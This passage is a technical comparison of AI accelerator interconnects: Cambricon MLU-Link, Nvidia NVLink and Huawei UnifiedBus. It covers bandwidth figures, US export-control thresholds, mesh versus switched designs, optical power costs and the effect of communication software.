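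Even a detailed training result would not be enough on its own to judge MLU-Link, because training speed also depends on the chips, their memory and the rest of the software. A useful report would give the model, the number of cards, how engineers divided the work and the share of each training step spent waiting for communication.

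## How does MLU-Link compare with NVLink and Huawei's interconnects?

NVLink is Nvidia's proprietary link between accelerators, and NVSwitch is the switch chip that directs its traffic. Huawei has developed two links for its Ascend accelerators, which it calls NPUs (neural processing units). The older link is HCCS, and the newer one is UnifiedBus (Lingqu, or 灵衢, in Chinese). Huawei builds its supernodes around UnifiedBus.

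The table lists each accelerator's bandwidth, the share it can use with one other accelerator, and the number of accelerators in a group. All rates are in GB/s and include both directions.

| Accelerator and system | Per accelerator | Between two accelerators | Group size | Status and basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Products of 2019 to 2021* | | | | |
| Cambricon MLU290 | 600 | 100 | 4 or 8 | Shipped; total reported, pair figure inferred |
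| Cambricon MLU370-M8 | 200 | 50 per port | Not published | Specified; pair figure calculated |
| Nvidia A100 with NVSwitch | 600 | 600 | 8 | Shipped; specified |
| Huawei Ascend 910, Atlas 800 | 25 over RoCE; HCCS not listed | Not listed | 8 | Shipped; RoCE figure calculated |
| *Products of 2025 and 2026* | | | | |
| Cambricon MLU590 | No figure found | No figure found | No figure found | Launch date uncertain |
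| Nvidia Blackwell, NVLink 5 | 1,800 | 1,800 | 72 | Shipped; specified |
| Nvidia Vera Rubin, NVLink 6 | 3,600 | 3,600 | 72 | Launch planned for late 2026; specified |
| Huawei Ascend 910C, CloudMatrix384 | About 800 | Up to about 800 | 384 | Shipped; calculated |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT, Atlas 650E | 1,680 | 112 | 16 | On Huawei's product list; pair figure calculated |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT, Atlas 950 | 1,680 | Not published | 1,024 | In commercial use; specified |
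| Huawei Ascend 960 supernode | About 2,200 | Not published | 4,096 | In testing; planned figures |

### The MLU290, the A100 and the Ascend 910

The MLU290 and Nvidia's A100, which came out in 2020, are rated for the same interconnect bandwidth. Each A100 has 12 NVLink connections of 50 GB/s. In an eight-GPU server, two of these connections go to each of six NVSwitch chips, and every switch can forward data to any other GPU. An A100 can therefore use its full 600 GB/s to communicate with one other GPU.

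When two cards are wired directly to each other, they can exchange data only through the ports that connect them. Each port carries 100 GB/s on the MLU290, assuming that chip has six ports, and 50 GB/s on the M8.

How much this matters depends on the traffic. A well-arranged ring all-reduce keeps every port busy, so the MLU290 could in principle match the A100. The comparison is much less favourable when a card passes activations to the next pipeline stage. Sending the 268 MB in the Llama example would take 0.9 milliseconds between two A100s, 5.4 milliseconds over one MLU290 port and 10.7 milliseconds over one M8 port.

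Huawei's first Ascend training chip, the Ascend 910, dates from 2019. Huawei's *Atlas 800 Training Server* brochure describes a machine with eight of these chips and eight 100 Gb/s RoCE ports. That is one port per chip, or 25 GB/s in both directions combined, the same rate as the RoCE connection in Cambricon's M8 manual. Inside the server, the chips communicate over HCCS, but the brochure lists no bandwidth for it. The RoCE figure is for traffic between servers, so it is not comparable to MLU-Link's 200 or 600 GB/s.

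### The 600 GB/s export threshold

In October 2022, the US Commerce Department also made 600 GB/s a legal threshold. It restricted exports to China of chips whose connections to other chips carried at least 600 GB/s, counting both directions, and whose computing score was at least 4,800. The score is the number of operations the chip performs per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operand.

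The A100 met both conditions, with a score of 624 × 8 = 4,992. Nvidia responded with the A800, a version for China with NVLink cut to 400 GB/s. The MLU290 met the bandwidth condition, but its score was too low, at 512 × 8 = 4,096. The rule can't be why the MLU370-M8 has a slower link, because Cambricon had written that card's manual more than a year earlier.

The department dropped the bandwidth condition in October 2023, so chipmakers could no longer exempt a chip by slowing its link. The revised rule uses the computing score and the score per square millimetre of chip area. For data-centre chips that score between 2,400 and 4,800, restrictions begin at 1.6 points per square millimetre. The MLU290 would reach that threshold unless its die were larger than 2,560 square millimetres, about three times the largest die that standard chipmaking equipment can print.

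These rules affect Cambricon mainly through its suppliers, because US controls also cover some chips that foreign factories make with American technology. In December 2022 the department added Cambricon to its Entity List, which restricts supplies to named companies regardless of their chips' bandwidth.

### NVLink and UnifiedBus in 2025 and 2026

Nvidia doubled NVLink's bandwidth in each of its last two generations. NVLink 5 gives each Blackwell GPU 1,800 GB/s and connects 72 of them in one rack. Nvidia specifies 3,600 GB/s per GPU for NVLink 6 in the Vera Rubin NVL72 rack, or about 260 terabytes per second (TB/s) for all 72 GPUs.

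At these rates, the 470 MB tensor-parallel exchange would take at least 4.7 milliseconds on an MLU370-M8, 0.52 over NVLink 5 and 0.26 over NVLink 6. Cambricon's last published figure is for the M8, a 2021 design, so the eighteenfold gap with NVLink 6 reflects the figure's age as well as the difference between the companies. The MLU590 may be considerably closer.

Huawei's most widely deployed supernode uses 384 Ascend 910C chips. Huawei sells the machine as the Atlas 900 A3 and rents it through its cloud as CloudMatrix384. TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry's first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026) reports that more than 1,000 supernodes with the 910C were in place by September 2026.

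*Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (Zuo, Lin and colleagues, 2025) counts bandwidth in only one direction, so comparisons with Nvidia can easily be wrong by a factor of two. *StrataCL* (Hu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) lists nearly 400 GB/s for Huawei's link but doesn't say whether that counts one direction or both. In his 2025 speech *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*, Eric Xu, a Huawei chairman, said the Ascend 950 has 2 TB/s of interconnect bandwidth, 2.5 times that of the 910C. This implies 800 GB/s for the 910C, which fits the *StrataCL* figure if 400 GB/s is the rate in each direction.

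The Ascend 950 supernode in Huawei's catalogue is much smaller than the one the company announced. In September 2025, Huawei's Eric Xu promised an Atlas 950 SuperPoD with up to 8,192 chips, each with 2,000 GB/s of link bandwidth and 144 GB of memory. Huawei's *Atlas 950 SuperPoD Product Specifications* lists at most 1,024 chips, each with 1,680 GB/s and 96 GB. The larger version may still come, since 陶 (2026), in *从Atlas 950 SuperPoD真机首秀，看WAIC 2026释放的信号*, describes a 1,024-chip machine on show in Shanghai but still gives 8,192 as the maximum.

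Ascend 950 supernodes have entered commercial use, and Huawei planned to open a cloud service based on them in China on 30 September 2026 and elsewhere on 30 November, according to TechNode's *Huawei sets commercial launch dates for Ascend 950 AI cluster cloud service* (2026). Huawei is also deploying a cluster of 256,000 cards, according to a company announcement in LiveNews.co.nz, *Huawei Pioneers a New Computing Architecture for the AI Era* (2026). At 1,024 cards per supernode, the cluster would need 250 supernodes, joined by a slower network.

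The Ascend 960 supernode is still in testing, and Huawei expects the first 960 chips in early 2027. Huawei has already reduced the supernode's planned size from 15,488 chips to 4,096. Forrester's *Huawei Connect 2025* lists a bandwidth of 2.2 TB/s per chip, which is consistent with the total Eric Xu announced for the larger version. Huawei could still lower the per-chip figure, as it did for the Ascend 950.

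Total bandwidth is a poor way to compare these systems because it grows with the number of chips. Eric Xu said the 8,192-chip Atlas 950 has 62 times the total bandwidth of Nvidia's upcoming rack. The 1,024-chip version has 6.6 times the rack's total bandwidth, with 14 times as many accelerators. Huawei's totals are higher because it connects far more chips, even though each Nvidia GPU has more than twice the bandwidth of an Ascend 950.

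### Huawei's switched and mesh designs

CloudMatrix384 sends all its UnifiedBus traffic through switches. Zuo and colleagues describe servers with eight NPUs and seven switch chips. Each switch chip has 16 links to a second tier of switches in separate racks. A server's links to the second tier have the same total capacity as its internal links, so traffic leaving the server doesn't face a drop in bandwidth.

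Zuo and colleagues report that bandwidth is less than 3% lower between servers than within a server, and that latency rises by less than a microsecond. Hu and colleagues measured larger differences, with one-way bandwidth falling 12%, from 170 GB/s to 150 GB/s, and latency rising from 0.7 to 2.1 microseconds. The two teams, which both include Huawei engineers, may have used different tests. Even a 12% drop is small compared with the eightfold difference between MLU-Link and RoCE on the M8.

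A group this large lets engineers spread a model's experts across many dies. Zuo and colleagues ran DeepSeek-R1 with one expert on each of 320 dies (an Ascend 910C contains two), all within one scale-up network. With four or eight cards in a group, most of the traffic to and from the experts would have to use a slower network.

Switching every connection is expensive, and Huawei engineers have argued that training doesn't need it. In *UB-Mesh*, Liao, Liu and colleagues (2025) analysed the traffic from training a model with about 2 trillion parameters. Tensor parallelism and sequence parallelism (dividing long inputs among accelerators) produced 97% of it. This traffic usually stays within a small group of neighbouring accelerators. Data parallelism, whose traffic often has to cross the cluster, produced 1.3%.

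Their design therefore gives nearby accelerators the most bandwidth. Each NPU connects directly to every other NPU on its board, then to NPUs on other boards in the rack, and this pattern repeats over longer distances, with less bandwidth. If the 64 NPUs in a rack form an eight-by-eight grid, each has 14 direct neighbours and can reach any other NPU in at most two steps, while a grid of 64 M8s would need up to eight steps.

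Liao and colleagues found that the mesh needed 98% fewer large switches and 93% fewer optical modules than a fully switched network, while training performance stayed within 7% of that network's. These results come from Huawei, which designed the mesh. Expert parallelism made up only 1.5% of the traffic in the example, and a model that relies on it more heavily could lose more performance with fewer switches.

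A system can also combine the two approaches. The slides in *UB-mesh* (Liao, 2025) show 128 racks, each with a mesh of 64 NPUs, connected by a layer of switches. That makes 8,192 NPUs in total, the size Huawei announced for the Atlas 950 the following month.

Huawei's closest equivalent to Cambricon's direct wiring is in a smaller machine, the Atlas 650E. Huawei's *Atlas 650E Server Specifications* describes a full mesh of 16 NPUs across two servers. Each NPU has 784 GB/s of bandwidth when one server works alone and 1,680 GB/s when two work together. Both figures come to 112 GB/s per neighbour (784 ÷ 7 and 1,680 ÷ 15), so each pair of NPUs almost certainly has its own 112 GB/s connection.

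That is barely more than the 100 GB/s inferred for one MLU290 port. The Ascend 950's total is much higher because it has 15 such connections instead of six. Huawei's newer machine may therefore have little advantage over Cambricon's old one for traffic between a single pair of chips, unless it also sends data through other chips.

### Optical links and their cost in power

Eric Xu said copper cables can connect two cabinets at most, so Huawei's larger supernodes need optical links. Nvidia avoids optical links by keeping all 72 GPUs in one rack, where about 5,000 copper cables connect them to the switches. Its roadmap goes up to 1,152 GPUs and includes optical connections.

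In *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025) count 6,912 optical transceivers in Huawei's system, or 18 per accelerator, most of them for the scale-up network. They estimate that the system uses 4.1 times as much power as Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a Blackwell rack, for not quite twice the computing performance, so each calculation takes about 2.5 times as much energy.

The optics only partly explain CloudMatrix384's high power use. The system has more than five times as many accelerators as the Nvidia rack and uses about a quarter less power per accelerator, even with the network included. But each Ascend chip has only about a third of a Blackwell GPU's performance. Patel and colleagues do not consider power a limiting factor in China, where electricity is abundant and advanced chips are scarce.

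The newer system also needs a lot of power. An Atlas 950 cabinet with 64 NPUs draws about 100 kilowatts, so the 16 cabinets of a 1,024-chip system would draw about 1.6 megawatts, not counting any separate switch cabinets.

Optical links also fail more often than copper ones. According to Liao's slides, a supernode with 512 processors has 3.9 brief dropouts a day. A dropout of more than 100 milliseconds can crash a processor that is waiting for data from another chip's memory. Huawei's remedies include spare optical lanes, alternative paths and automatic resending of lost data.

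For the Ascend 960, Huawei plans to replace plug-in optical modules with Hi-ONE, an optical unit that sits close to the chip. TechNode reports that 5,500 units replace 40,000 modules in a 4,096-chip system and save more than 550 kilowatts, or about 134 watts per chip. DoNews' *华为发布全球首个采用NPO的超节点* gives the number of modules as 48,000. The higher number is more plausible because 5,500 units, at the 7.2 Tb/s that DoNews lists for each, have the same total capacity as 49,500 modules of 800 Gb/s.

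### Why headline bandwidth is not enough

NVIDIA argues that the bandwidth on a spec sheet is useful but not enough for choosing a network, and that buyers should consider the performance of the whole system, including latency, switching, software and reliability. It has an obvious commercial interest in this argument because it sells all of these together, and also offers NVLink to companies that design their own chips. NVIDIA claims that NVLink has three times lower latency than standard Ethernet and allows text generation at up to 2.3 times the speed, but these figures don't show how NVLink compares with UnifiedBus or MLU-Link.

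The general point is sound, though, and some of the best evidence comes from Huawei's hardware. Hu and colleagues compared two ways for each accelerator to collect data from all the others on CloudMatrix384. With 64-kilobyte messages, sending directly to every partner at once was up to 4.5 times as fast as passing data around a ring. Waiting between the ring's many steps took about 77% of its time. The ring was faster for messages above 16 megabytes.

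For small messages, a card benefits from a direct or switched route to every partner, which an M8 in an eight-card server lacks.

Huawei's published latency figures differ. Eric Xu gave 2.1 microseconds for UnifiedBus in large supernodes, while 陶 gives a round trip of 3 microseconds for the Atlas 950. In *Huawei unveils new UnifiedBus computing architecture for SuperPoDs and clusters*, Baldock (2026) cites a company statement that the link cut the round trip from 7 microseconds to 2. Without the message size and measurement endpoints, these figures are only a rough guide.

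How programs access another card's memory also affects the delay. According to *Huawei Cloud Model-as-a-Service on the CloudMatrix384 SuperPod* (2025), any NPU in the system can directly read or write any other's memory. Hu and colleagues found that preparing memory for this kind of access was on average nine times as fast as for RDMA. NVLink also allows direct access, but it is unclear whether MLU-Link does.

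Switches can also do part of the calculation. NVSwitch can add up the data from several GPUs and return the total, which reduces the traffic in an all-reduce. In the Llama example, each GPU would send little more than its own 268 MB, instead of the 470 MB a ring requires. Directly wired MLU-Link cards have no switch to do this. Cambricon has not said whether the switch chip it is developing will support it.

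Software can substantially change interconnect performance on the same hardware. Huawei's standard communications library copies data into a separate buffer before sending it. Hu and colleagues wrote a library that avoids these copies and spreads the work more evenly across each chip. It raised the bandwidth of common collective operations by up to 1.6 times and made training steps for a language model up to 1.4 times as fast.

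Communication can also use processing capacity that would otherwise go to training. On the Ascend 910C, Hu and colleagues needed 24 of a die's 48 vector cores to reach 95% of peak link bandwidth. The new library can use a separate copying engine for transfers, which frees the cores for calculation. Cambricon has published no comparable measurements for CNCL, so it isn't known how much of an MLU's computing power is left for training when MLU-Link runs at full speed.
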